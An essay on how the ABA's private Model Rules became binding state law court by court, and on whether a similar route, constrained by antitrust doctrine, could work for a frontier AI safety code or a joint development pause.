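# The ABA Model Rules as a Template for Frontier AI Safety Codes: How a Private Model Code Becomes Law State by State

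## How a private model code becomes binding on lawyers

The Model Rules of Professional Conduct are ethics rules for American lawyers on matters such as fees, confidentiality, conflicts of interest and honesty towards courts. The American Bar Association (ABA), a private association of lawyers, approved them in 1983 and has amended them many times since. They are a model code, a template for lawmakers that has no legal force until a jurisdiction adopts it. Every US state now disciplines its lawyers under some version of them. States have recently begun to write safety rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, and a private body could in principle draft a model code for those too. Whether that could work depends a good deal on how this process works for lawyers.

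### The ABA and its House of Delegates

The ABA was founded in 1878. Membership is voluntary, and most lawyers do not join. It had about 150,000 paying members in 2024–25, while the United States had some 1.3 million practising lawyers. The ABA cannot grant or revoke a law licence. According to the reference entry *American Bar Association* (2018), it has no formal authority to discipline lawyers who break its ethics code, though it influences the state bodies that discipline them.

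State bar associations differ in their authority over lawyers. Levin (2020), in *The End of Mandatory State Bars*, counted 31 states, plus the District of Columbia, where lawyers must belong to the bar to practise. Many of these mandatory bars are state agencies or arms of the state's supreme court, and they typically handle some part of admission or discipline. Elsewhere the state bar is a voluntary body like the ABA. The New York State Bar Association (2026) said in a July notice that it neither licenses nor disciplines anyone, and it directed complainants to the grievance committees of the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeals court.

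The ABA makes policy through its House of Delegates. According to the D.C. Bar, which elects some of the delegates, the House has about 600 members and meets twice a year, and two-thirds of its members represent state, local and special-focus bars. This helps a model rule later, because many of the delegates who vote on it come from the bars that will then study it.

A new model rule usually starts in an ABA committee, as did a recent amendment to Rule 1.16, which covers when a lawyer must turn down or drop a client. Two standing committees wanted lawyers to look more closely at their clients' activities, and they circulated at least three discussion drafts for comment, according to the page for the American Bar Association's *Revised Resolution 100*. The ABA's House of Delegates approved the amendment in August 2023 after a long debate. The vote was 216 to 102, according to Legal News' *ABA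 House of Delegates strengthens rule on duty of lawyers*, so little more than a third of the 597 delegates voted for the change.

At that point the new text bound nobody, because the House speaks for a private association and its resolutions express that association's views. In February 2026 the delegates adopted a Kansas Bar Association proposal urging state bars to survey the economics of law practice, according to the American Bar Association's *2026 midyear daily journal* (2026). At the same meeting they approved new wording for Rule 1.14, on clients who have difficulty making reasoned decisions, according to the ABA Journal's *model rules changes aim to help avoid ableism*. The two votes have the same legal status, but a model rule differs in what follows the vote. After the House added a ban on discrimination and harassment to Rule 8.4 in 2016, an ABA committee set out to work with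 the states to get it adopted, according to the ABA Journal's *ABA House of Delegates discuss diversity, discrimination issues at 2016 annual meeting*.

### Why courts hold the power

A private model code binds lawyers only when someone with public authority makes it binding, usually the state's highest court. Courts have long decided who may represent others before them, so they could also set conditions for that permission and withdraw it from people who broke them. Many state supreme courts treat this power as inherent in the judicial branch. In Arkansas it is also written into the state constitution, which voters amended in 1938 to give the supreme court authority over the practice of law (Arkansas Supreme Court Committee on Professional Conduct, *2025 Annual Report*, 2025).

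The ABA's drafters defended this arrangement in the preamble to the Model Rules, which the Arkansas Supreme Court reprinted in full in *Matter of Arkansas Bar Ass'n* (1985). They called the profession "largely self-governing", with ultimate authority resting mostly in the courts. They argued that "the occasion for government regulation is obviated" so long as lawyers meet their obligations, and that self-regulation keeps lawyers independent of the government they sometimes have to challenge. Any industry that prefers to write its own rules could make the first argument, but the argument about independence is specific to lawyers.

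State legislatures also make some of the rules. In 2026 Colorado's passed two statutes on the business of law, one banning nonlawyer ownership of law firms and the other banning the sale of leads on potential clients, with damages of $10,000 per violation. The supreme court's ethics committee discussed the bills in April, including how to preserve the court's regulatory authority, according to minutes in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026). The legislators took account of that authority in both statutes. They stated in the leads statute that it does not limit the court's rule-making power, and in the ownership statute they defined a law firm partly by its compliance with the court's Rule 5.4.

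### Adoption, step by step

Arkansas followed the usual sequence. After the ABA approved the Model Rules on August 2, 1983, a special committee of the Arkansas Bar Association studied the text and recommended amendments. The association endorsed the amended version in January 1985 and asked the state supreme court to adopt it. In May the court invited objections from anyone interested and received none. The court's disciplinary committee wrote that the new rules were a definite improvement. On December 16, 1985, the Arkansas Supreme Court approved the rules, effective January 1, 1986, in an order a few paragraphs long with the full text attached.

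That order was the adoption. Everything before it, the ABA's vote included, was advice.

Arkansas made nine changes to the ABA's text. Some were minor, such as a comment explaining that the rule against unreasonable fees does not forbid free work. Others changed what lawyers could do. The ABA's text let lawyers reveal a client's confidences to prevent a crime likely to cause imminent death or substantial bodily harm; Arkansas let them do so to prevent any crime. Arkansas also required lawyers who write to prospective clients to mark the letters "advertising" and keep copies for five years. The ABA had expected such changes. Robert Meserve, who chaired the drafting commission when it finished, wrote in the introduction to the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* that the rules, "like all model legislation", would be modified locally.

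When the House amends a model rule, a state that has already adopted the rules keeps its existing version until its court acts. Colorado's committee took up the new Rule 1.14 in April 2026, two months after the House vote. Members found the wording clearer and less paternalistic, and formed a five-person subcommittee to consider recommending matching changes. The committee's July agenda also listed a report on other states' adoption of Rule 1.16, three years after the House had amended it. The Indiana Lawyer's *ABA resolution strengthens requirement for attorney vigilance* reports that the Indiana Supreme Court's spokesperson did not know whether the court's rules committee was aware of the Rule 1.16 amendment, but called it exactly the sort of thing the committee would look at.

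Some federal courts adopt the Model Rules through incorporation by reference, which means giving an outside document legal force by citing it in a law instead of reproducing its text. The US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, for instance, adopts the Model Rules by name in its own rules of practice. The ABA wrote the text, but its legal force still comes from the court's rule.

### One rule, from ABA text to sanction

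Rule 1.3 is a single sentence: "A lawyer shall act with reasonable diligence and promptness in representing a client." The Arkansas Supreme Court adopted it unchanged in 1985 and kept it when it thoroughly revised its rules in 2005. Each rule is followed by a comment that guides interpretation, but only the rule's text is binding. The comment on Rule 1.3, for example, states that "no professional shortcoming is more widely resented than procrastination".

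A lawyer who breaks the rule faces discipline. The drafters stated that a violation should not by itself give anyone a right to sue, so the rule is enforced against the lawyer's licence. In Arkansas, the staff of the Office of Professional Conduct investigate complaints. If they find enough evidence, they bring a formal complaint before a panel of five lawyers and two non-lawyers appointed by the supreme court. The lightest sanction is a private warning. The public sanctions, in order of severity, are a caution, a reprimand, suspension and disbarment. Lawyers' annual licence fees fund the system, which costs about $1.1 million a year.

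Most complaints end without a sanction. The office opened 728 files in 2025, and by the end of the year it had closed 347 of them for lack of probable cause, while 333 were still pending. Twelve lawyers received a public sanction that year. The Arkansas Supreme Court Committee on Professional Conduct found violations of Rule 1.3 more often than of any other rule, 14 times in all. In one of those cases, a lawyer in Conway missed the deadline for a client's brief and then did nothing about it for eight months. The state court of appeals referred the matter, and in November 2025 the committee issued a public caution and charged $150 in costs, citing Rule 1.3 and two others. ABA delegates had approved the one-sentence rule in 1983, and a court order made it binding on Arkansas lawyers in 1985.

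Disbarment takes longer, and in Arkansas the supreme court orders it. It ends a lawyer's privilege to practise and removes the lawyer's name from the official list. Chief Justice Karen Baker (2025) describes one such case in *Brech v. Bloodman*. The committee suspended the lawyer in March 2016 and petitioned for disbarment on April 1, eventually alleging 176 violations. A special judge heard the evidence, found 121 violations proved and recommended disbarment. The court agreed on May 29, 2025, more than nine years after the petition.

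Rule 1.3 was at issue in that case because the lawyer had taken $25,000 to defend a man on federal drug charges, got the trial postponed, and spent the extra months on personal lawsuits. The special judge also found that the lawyer had advised the client to have witnesses killed, and found sixteen violations involving knowing dishonesty across the matters. These findings were more serious than the delay, which alone would probably not have led to disbarment.

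To decide the penalty, the judges used a list of aggravating and mitigating factors that the ABA had drafted and the Arkansas court had adopted in a 1998 decision. A second ABA text had thus become Arkansas law, this time through a ruling in a case rather than a general order adopting a code.

### Model codes and uniform acts

A model code is easily confused with a uniform act, but its drafters expect states to make changes. A state can rewrite the confidentiality rule, as Arkansas did, and still have done what the drafters hoped for. Uniform acts come mainly from the Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers that asks legislatures to enact them unchanged. The commission drafts them for subjects in which differences between states are themselves the problem. The best-known example is the Uniform Commercial Code, which the commission wrote with the American Law Institute. A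 seller in Ohio with a buyer in Texas would like the same contract rules to apply in both states. States do change uniform acts, but each change defeats part of the purpose.

Lawyers can tolerate variation between states' rules because most practise in one state or a few. An AI developer generally releases the same model in all fifty, so variation is more of a nuisance and the case for a text that states would enact word for word is stronger.

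### Frontier AI developers and the states

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable AI models. State laws define them as companies that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are called large frontier developers and have heavier duties. The main one is to publish a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. A typical framework covers which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what test results would trigger stronger safeguards, and who in the company decides. Several developers were publishing such documents before any state required it.

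SB 53, which California passed in 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. These laws are not about other harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool or a chatbot's bad medical advice.

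States acted before Congress partly because they have general power to legislate for their residents' safety. Congress could override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. But members who want a federal safety standard and members who mainly want to stop state AI laws have not agreed on a text, and Congress has so far enacted neither a standard nor a bar on state laws.

State supreme courts license lawyers and can disbar them, but no court has similar power over AI developers, and legislatures have written the rules for these companies themselves. It is unclear whether a privately drafted safety code for frontier developers could still gain the kind of influence the Model Rules have, and by what legal routes. California complicates the answer. It kept separate rules for its lawyers until 2018, and it is missing from the American Bar Association's *Jurisdictions That Have Adopted the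 ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018), a list last updated that March. California also wrote its own text on frontier AI, but this time other states copied it.

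## 1887 to 1983: how the bar drafted its codes, and what competition law allowed

### Alabama's code and the 1908 Canons

Like California's AI law, American codes of legal ethics began in one state and spread to others. The first was Alabama's, which Thomas Goode Jones, a Montgomery lawyer and later governor, proposed in 1881. The Alabama State Bar, then a voluntary association, set up a committee and approved Jones's code at its annual meeting in 1887. Leading lawyers had been complaining that colleagues who worked for railroads did whatever their clients told them, and *Honor, Conscience, and Rules* (Ariens, 2023) traces the proposal to this worry about lost independence. Jones took much of the content from George Sharswood, a Pennsylvania judge who had published lectures on professional ethics in 1854. Most of the 57 rules relied on the lawyer's own conscience.

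Two state bars quickly copied Alabama's code, but no others followed for almost a decade. By 1906 ten more states, including Georgia, Michigan and Colorado, had adopted it with only minor changes, according to the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Ala. Jud. Ethics, Preamble*. In a 1905 speech, President Theodore Roosevelt criticised elite lawyers for serving the wealthy at the public's expense, and the ABA responded by appointing a committee, which included Jones, to consider a code. On August 27, 1908, the ABA approved its Canons of Professional Ethics, which drew mainly on Alabama's code, according to the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct Preface*.

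The first national model was an edited version of a text that lawyers in eleven states already had. The parallel with California is loose, because the AI text that other states copied from California was a statute, while a private association wrote Alabama's code, which had no more legal force than the ABA's.

The Canons remained the main guide for lawyers in most states for more than sixty years, but they gave disciplinary panels little they could enforce. Schneyer (2011), in *When Realism and Idealism Collided in Fred Zacharias's Work*, calls them "vague and moralistic by today's standards". Their legal status was also weak. According to Schneyer (1989), in *Professionalism as Bar Politics*, all but 13 states had adopted them by 1920, but mostly just by a resolution of the state's bar association. A lawyer could not lose their licence for breaking a code adopted that way.

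Some bar leaders in 1908 hoped and expected that the Canons would become law. But state supreme courts at the time rarely used their power to make rules, so better drafting might not have helped much.

### The 1969 Model Code

In 1964 the ABA's president, Lewis Powell, later a US Supreme Court justice, asked for a review of the Canons. The House of Delegates approved the replacement, the Model Code of Professional Responsibility, on August 12, 1969. The Code had three layers. Nine canons stated general principles. Under each canon, "ethical considerations" described what lawyers should aspire to, and "disciplinary rules" set the minimum below which they risked punishment. One ethical consideration, for example, discouraged lawyers from turning down cases lightly, while one disciplinary rule banned partnership agreements that restrict a lawyer's right to practise after leaving the firm. A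 panel can check whether a contract contains such a clause, but it has to form an opinion on whether a lawyer refused a case "lightly".

An ABA special committee pushed states to adopt the Model Code, and most did so within a few years, usually by court order. As late as 1980, the Wisconsin supreme court's rules held the state's lawyers to whatever standards the ABA set "from time to time," so an ABA vote could change Wisconsin law without any further act by the court.

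The 1969 code also made little substantive change to the Canons, according to *The Kutak Commission*, the law firm Kutak Rock's account of the next round of drafting. States were mostly accepting old duties in an enforceable form, which probably made the decision to adopt the code easier.

The layers also caused some problems. Massachusetts and Oklahoma left out the ethical considerations. Texas and Virginia kept them but dropped the statement that they were only aspirations, so lawyers there could not be sure whether the considerations were binding.

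### The Kutak Commission and the fight over client fraud

By 1977 Watergate, in which many of the wrongdoers were lawyers, had badly damaged the profession's reputation. That summer the ABA's president, William Spann, appointed a commission to review the profession's standards, with Robert Kutak, a lawyer from Omaha, as chair. The commission's chief drafter, Geoffrey Hazard, thought the 1969 code's basic attitude was "my client, first, last and always". The commission wanted lawyers to owe more to the courts and the public. One member argued at a 1977 meeting that the commission should not hesitate to propose standards the bar might dislike. Ariens (2023) points out in *What's the Point of an Ethics Code?* that it was unclear how such proposals would pass, since the bar would vote on them.

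In 1979 Kutak sent a working draft to a limited group of ABA members, and critics attacked both the text and the selective circulation. A public discussion draft followed in January 1980, with hearings around the country. A trial lawyers' foundation published a rival code that June, and the National Organization of Bar Counsel, whose members prosecute disciplinary cases, proposed amending the 1969 code instead. Wisconsin's state bar spent $20,000 on a committee to study the proposals. By the proposed final draft of May 1981, the commission had removed most of the references to fairness and the public interest.

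The most bitter dispute was over what a lawyer may do about a client's fraud. Under the original 1969 code, a lawyer who learned that a client had used the representation to defraud someone had to reveal the fraud if the client refused to rectify it. In 1972 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued two law firms for letting a merger close after they learned that the financial statements were misleading. The bar reacted by protecting confidentiality. In 1974 the House of Delegates exempted privileged communications from the duty to reveal fraud, and in 1975 an ABA ethics opinion read the exemption so broadly that little of the duty remained.

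In 1981, Kutak's commission proposed that lawyers be allowed, but not required, to reveal confidences to prevent a client's crime or fraud that was likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial financial loss. They could also do so to repair the damage from a fraud in which the client had used their services. Opponents, led by the American College of Trial Lawyers, argued that clients would stop confiding in their lawyers, who would then lose the chance to talk them out of wrongdoing. Supporters thought it indefensible to make a lawyer whose work had helped a fraud stay silent while the victims lost their money.

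The House debated only the rule on fees at its August 1982 meeting before it ran out of time. Kutak died of a heart attack in January 1983. When the delegates met again in New Orleans that February, they faced 216 proposed amendments. Over two days they struck out the fraud provisions. That left the narrow exception for violent crimes that Arkansas later widened, and another for lawyers protecting themselves in a dispute. The two sides then negotiated informally and settled on a comment that let a lawyer who quits also disown documents prepared for the client. The lawyer could thus warn outsiders that something was wrong without telling them what it was. The House approved the complete Model Rules in August 1983.

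The trial lawyers had won on confidentiality, but the commission got the form it wanted, since the Model Rules have no separate layer of aspirations. Robert Meserve, who succeeded Kutak as chairman, wrote in the American Bar Association's official introduction that the House of Delegates had adopted many amendments, "particularly in the area of confidentiality". Kutak Rock, the law firm that bears Kutak's name, maintains that the delegates made only minor revisions to the commission's work, which is hard to reconcile with Meserve's account.

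The victory lasted until 2003, when the House voted to let lawyers reveal serious financial frauds, much as Kutak's commission had proposed. Moliterno's *The Trouble With Lawyer Regulation* describes how the bar's defence of confidentiality in corporate fraud collapsed after the Enron scandal, largely under pressure from the SEC. By the time of the vote, the SEC was writing its own conduct rules for lawyers who practised before it.

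Schneyer reconstructed the drafting from the commission's archive. The equivalent papers from the 1960s were deliberately destroyed. He treats the drafting as "de facto law making by a private group", and he doubts the general theories about why professions write codes, including the cynical ones. He found a divided profession, in which lawyers' views on ethics followed from the kind of law they practiced. Writing again in 2011, he called ABA rule-making "a fractious exercise in interest group politics". Some of the politics was aimed at people outside the bar. In one original comment to the confidentiality rule, the drafters advised a presumption against other laws overriding it, and Schneyer thinks they clearly meant this to influence judges.

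The fraud provision would mainly have helped people cheated by lawyers' clients, and they had no delegates in the House. An AI safety code written by developers would have the same gap, because the people most exposed to a catastrophe would mostly have no say in drafting it. The drafting would also involve far fewer participants than the ABA's six-year argument did.

### Private agreements and state orders

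While the commission worked, the ABA's existing code was under attack as a restraint of trade. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned a California programme to prop up raisin prices, the Supreme Court held that the Act does not apply to restraints that a state itself imposes. Under this doctrine, known as state action immunity, the identity of the rule-maker was decisive, as lawyers discovered in the 1970s.

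Lewis and Ruth Goldfarb were buying a house in Fairfax County, Virginia, and needed a title examination, which only a lawyer could legally perform. The first lawyer they asked quoted the price in the county bar association's minimum-fee schedule, 1 per cent of the property's value. They wrote to 36 others. Nineteen replied, and none would charge less. The Virginia State Bar, a state agency, had backed such schedules by warning in ethics opinions that lawyers who habitually undercut them might be guilty of misconduct. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court held that this was price fixing and that the learned professions have no general exemption from antitrust law. State action immunity did not apply because Virginia, acting as sovereign through its legislature or its supreme court, had not required the schedule.

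The following year, the Justice Department sued the ABA, alleging that it had conspired to restrain trade by adopting and distributing its 1969 code, which severely restricted advertising, and by helping to enforce it through ethics opinions. The department dropped the case in 1978, after the ABA promised to stop promoting the code or aiding its enforcement, so no court decided whether publishing a model code can itself break the law. The ABA had approved the text in 1969 as the Code of Professional Responsibility, but by 1979 it was publishing it as the *Model* Code, a title that suits a document offered to the states as advice.

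Meanwhile, the same advertising restrictions came before the Supreme Court as state law. John Bates and Van O'Steen ran a low-cost legal clinic in Phoenix, and in February 1976 they advertised their prices for uncontested divorces and other routine work in a newspaper. Arizona's supreme court, which had adopted the ABA's advertising ban as its own rule, censured them. They argued that the ban violated the Sherman Act. In *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977), the justices unanimously held that state action immunity protected the ban from that claim, because the state's highest court had made the rule and reviewed its enforcement. Bates and O'Steen still won, because five justices found that banning truthful advertisements of this kind violated the First Amendment, and state action immunity is no defence to a First Amendment claim.

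The ABA, then, had to defend its advertising rules as an alleged conspiracy, while an Arizona court could impose them on every lawyer in the state without breaching antitrust law. Clients paid more either way, but the doctrine lets a state, and not a group of competitors, decide that competition should give way to something else. Voters can hold state officials responsible for that decision, whereas competitors stand to gain from the restraint and answer to nobody for it.

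A sincere concern for safety does not change this. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule against discussing price with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society defended the rule by arguing that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The justices did not need to decide whether bidding made buildings less safe, because Congress had chosen competition. Engineers who thought it too dangerous for their industry had to make that argument to Congress. The Court left room for ethical norms that regulate or promote competition, such as a rule against deceiving clients.

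*Hoover v. Ronwin* (1984) concerned practicing lawyers working on a state court's behalf. Edward Ronwin failed the Arizona bar exam in 1974 and sued lawyers on the committee that graded it, alleging that they had set the pass mark to limit the number of new competitors. The Supreme Court held them immune from antitrust liability by four votes to three. Arizona's supreme court had appointed the committee, required it to file its grading formula in advance, and kept the final decision on every applicant. The majority therefore treated the restraint as the state court's own, even if the committee had done all the work. Justice Powell, who had commissioned the 1969 code as ABA president, wrote the opinion.

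### What active supervision adds

States often leave more of the decision to private parties than Arizona did. California once required wine producers to file resale prices with the state and punished wholesalers who sold for less, but no official set the prices or checked whether they were reasonable. In *Midcal* (1980), the Supreme Court refused to let a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" protect what was really private price fixing. It held that such schemes are protected only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises what the private parties do.

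In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Court applied the supervision requirement to a state agency. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. When people without dental licences began whitening teeth at lower prices, dentists complained, and the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the whiteners and their suppliers to stop. State law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry, and no other official had reviewed the board's decision. The Court held, six to three, that a board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates has no antitrust immunity unless the state actively supervises it, even if the state calls the board an agency.

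The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, must have the power to veto or change it, and must not be a competitor in the same market. An unused power to intervene is not enough. The test also applies to lawyers. Arkansas disciplinary panels have a majority of lawyers, so a panel decision that restricted competition would probably need real review by the state supreme court to be safe under competition law.

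Private bodies that draft model codes for governments, and the companies that take part, also risk antitrust liability. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a private association's model electrical code, which state and local governments routinely adopted. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, which lost by four votes. Competitors may jointly ask a government for almost any law without antitrust liability, and the steel producers argued that they had only been lobbying governments indirectly. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against them, which covered the harm the code had done through its own influence on buyers. In 1982 the Court had held a mechanical engineers' society liable after volunteers on its boiler-code committee misused an official interpretation to discredit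 a rival's product.

### AI developers and a joint pause

A safety code that AI developers agreed among themselves would be subject to antitrust law, as the engineers' ethics rule was. The legal risk would depend on the code's content. A common method for testing models or reporting incidents would leave companies free to compete on price, quality and release dates, so courts would most likely apply the rule of reason. A clause on when to stop training or hold back a model would limit output, and agreements between competitors to limit output are normally illegal per se.

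Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, takes up this harder case. Anthropic had written that it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but there is also little reason to expect rivals to stop. A formal agreement risks being illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work. Verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause credible but would also be good evidence of an unlawful agreement.

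Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the potential harms are catastrophic and fall on people who are not party to any transaction. The engineers could have made a similar argument, since a collapsing bridge can kill people who never hired an engineer. The scale of harm is different, but the Supreme Court's reasoning in 1978 did not depend on scale.

The question became a practical one in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18 four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and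 SpaceXAI. They allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products and seek triple damages and an injunction. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the responses as acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they hardly need to. Their case is weaker on whether there was an agreement, because companies may lawfully react to each other's public statements, and several weeks of joint work on safety need not include a deal about pace.

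Federal officials were wary of the waiver idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), stressed that he was speaking personally, but told a Georgetown University audience that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He saw a bid to shut out new competitors, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Another senior American official thought enforcers needed to hear more before judging safety collaborations, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request as a ruse.

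Some antitrust lawyers think the danger is overstated. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection. Most expert contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, and the most common view was that existing law would be adequate with some added guidance from the agencies. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety under current law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third cited *Professional Engineers* to argue against accepting less competition in exchange for safety benefits.

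The optimists are probably right about ordinary safety work, such as shared tests, but their case is weaker for a binding pause. The guidance they favour could include a Justice Department business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing.

Legal doubt may already be limiting more modest cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, which the International Center for Law & Economics cites as a sign that antitrust concerns may constrain work on unreleased systems. The companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival, so the example is at most suggestive. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the FTC and the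 Justice Department in May for safe harbours covering joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. According to Just Security, a bipartisan bill in Congress would protect collaboration on AI security risks, following a 2015 precedent for cybersecurity. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. None of these measures had become law when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued.

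A binding public rule would largely remove the antitrust problem. Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, a company that complied would not be conspiring with its competitors. Under *Parker*, a state legislature could also impose such a duty. Developers could draft the text together and lobby for it, provided they did not enforce it among themselves before it became law.

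A state that wanted its code to keep up with the technology might do what Wisconsin once did and bind companies to whatever rules a private body issued from time to time. If developers controlled that body, the arrangement would closely resemble California's wine-pricing system. A state official with no stake in the industry would have to review each new restriction on its merits and have the power to reject it. The official would also need to know enough about frontier models to tell a necessary safety rule from one that mainly kept out competitors.

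## 1983 to 2026: how states adopted, altered and refused the Model Rules

### The adoption curve

New Jersey adopted the Model Rules on July 12, 1984, eleven months after the ABA approved them, and Arizona followed in September. According to the ABA's list of adoption dates, seven more states adopted them in 1985, ten in 1986 and six in 1987. South Dakota became the 25th in December 1987, less than four and a half years after the ABA's approval. Adoption had slowed by 1990, and only fourteen more states adopted the rules between 1992 and 2009, ending with New York in December 2008 and Maine in February 2009.

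| By the end of | States that had adopted |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 2 |
| 1985 | 9 |
| 1986 | 19 |
| 1987 | 25 |
| 1990 | 35 |
| 2000 | 42 |
| 2009 | 49 |
| 2018 | 50, counting California |

The last few states to adopt the Model Rules had a newer text to copy. In 1997 the ABA appointed a commission, called Ethics 2000, to review the rules, partly because the states' versions had diverged. The House of Delegates approved most of the commission's proposals in 2002, and seven states adopted the Model Rules between August of that year and 2009. It is debatable whether California counts as an adopter. Advocate Magazine's *The new Rules of Professional Conduct* maintains that in 2018 the state took over the ABA's numbering without adopting the Model Rules.

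New York's entry on the list is nearly as doubtful. Steven Krane chaired the state bar committee that steered the new rules through review. In the ABA Journal's *New York Makes Itself a 'Model' State*, he called the result "the New York code renumbered", because the courts had rejected most of the substantive changes the bar proposed. One rejected change would have let lawyers do some work in states where they hold no licence. Krane thought the main gain was that people could now find New York's rule on a subject under the same number as other states' rules. Robert Creamer, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, was happier. He said "we've succeeded beyond our wildest dreams", because a shared format was the most anyone had hoped for when the Ethics 2000 review began.

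Puerto Rico was the only jurisdiction on the ABA's list that had not adopted the rules. In 1970 its supreme court had approved a code based mainly on the ABA's 1908 Canons, which the ABA had replaced a year earlier. In March 2022 the court appointed a committee to review a draft of new rules, and the committee used the Model Rules as its starting point. The court twice asked for changes before it approved the text on June 17, 2025, according to the Supreme Court of Puerto Rico's *Approval of the Rules of Professional Conduct of Puerto Rico* (2025). The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, and the court ordered most lawyers to take six hours of classes on them by the end of the year. The rules also cover notaries, who in Puerto Rico are lawyers with the power to authenticate deeds.

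### Why states copied the ABA

Adopting an existing code takes much less time than drafting one. The ABA spent six years on the Model Rules, whereas Arkansas studied, amended and adopted them in a little over two. Most states also already used the ABA's 1969 code, so moving to its successor was the obvious course.

Legal education also gave states a reason to stay close to the Model Rules. Nearly every jurisdiction requires new lawyers to pass the Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination, a national test of the Model Rules, and law schools across the country teach the same rules. A state with an unrelated code would admit lawyers who had studied a different set of rules from the one they had to follow.

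A state that keeps the ABA's wording also gets free guidance, because the ABA's ethics committee publishes opinions on what the rules require. Hudson (2026), in *Client insists on lying in loan application?*, reports on a November opinion about a lawyer who knows that a client is about to commit a fraud. The committee recommended a "noisy withdrawal", the kind of warning to outsiders that the delegates had allowed in their 1983 compromise. These opinions are not binding, but a state bar with its own rule would have to work out the answer alone. The Supreme Court of Puerto Rico's *Rules of Professional Conduct of Puerto Rico* (2025) explicitly allow lawyers in doubt to consult the Model Rules and the commentary on them, although following the ABA does not by itself protect them from liability.

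Supporters of uniformity talk most about lawyers who work across state lines. Lucian Pera, who served on the Ethics 2000 Commission, told the ABA Journal in 2009 that even a divorce lawyer in Jackson, Tennessee, now had clients with new jobs or military postings elsewhere. When states' rules differ, such a lawyer first has to find out whose rules apply. Under an ABA opinion, a lawyer in a court case almost always follows the rules of the place where the court sits. For other work, according to the law firm Stinson, the lawyer has to weigh many factors, including where the client lives, where the deal may close, which state's law governs it and which state has the greatest interest in the lawyer's conduct.

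States with many decisions under an old code had more to lose by changing it, which is a more likely reason for the delays than these explanations. They are plausible, but they do not account for the timing. Every state had the exam, the law schools and the opinions, so those cannot explain why New Jersey took eleven months to adopt the Model Rules and New York took twenty-five years. Cross-border practice had grown by the time the late adopters acted, yet New York's courts rejected the rule that would have helped visiting lawyers.

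### What theory predicts

Scholars have studied private lawmaking mostly in commercial law. *The political economy of private legislatures*, a 1995 article by Schwartz and Robert Scott, examines the Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute. The institute is a society of lawyers, judges and academics that chooses its own members and publishes summaries of the law for courts to follow. The article treats each body as a small legislature, specifies what the participants want and the procedures a draft has to pass through, and uses formal models to work out which texts would survive. Procedure matters a good deal in such bodies. At the institute, a few academics write each draft, and the full membership spends at most a day and a half a year on any one subject.

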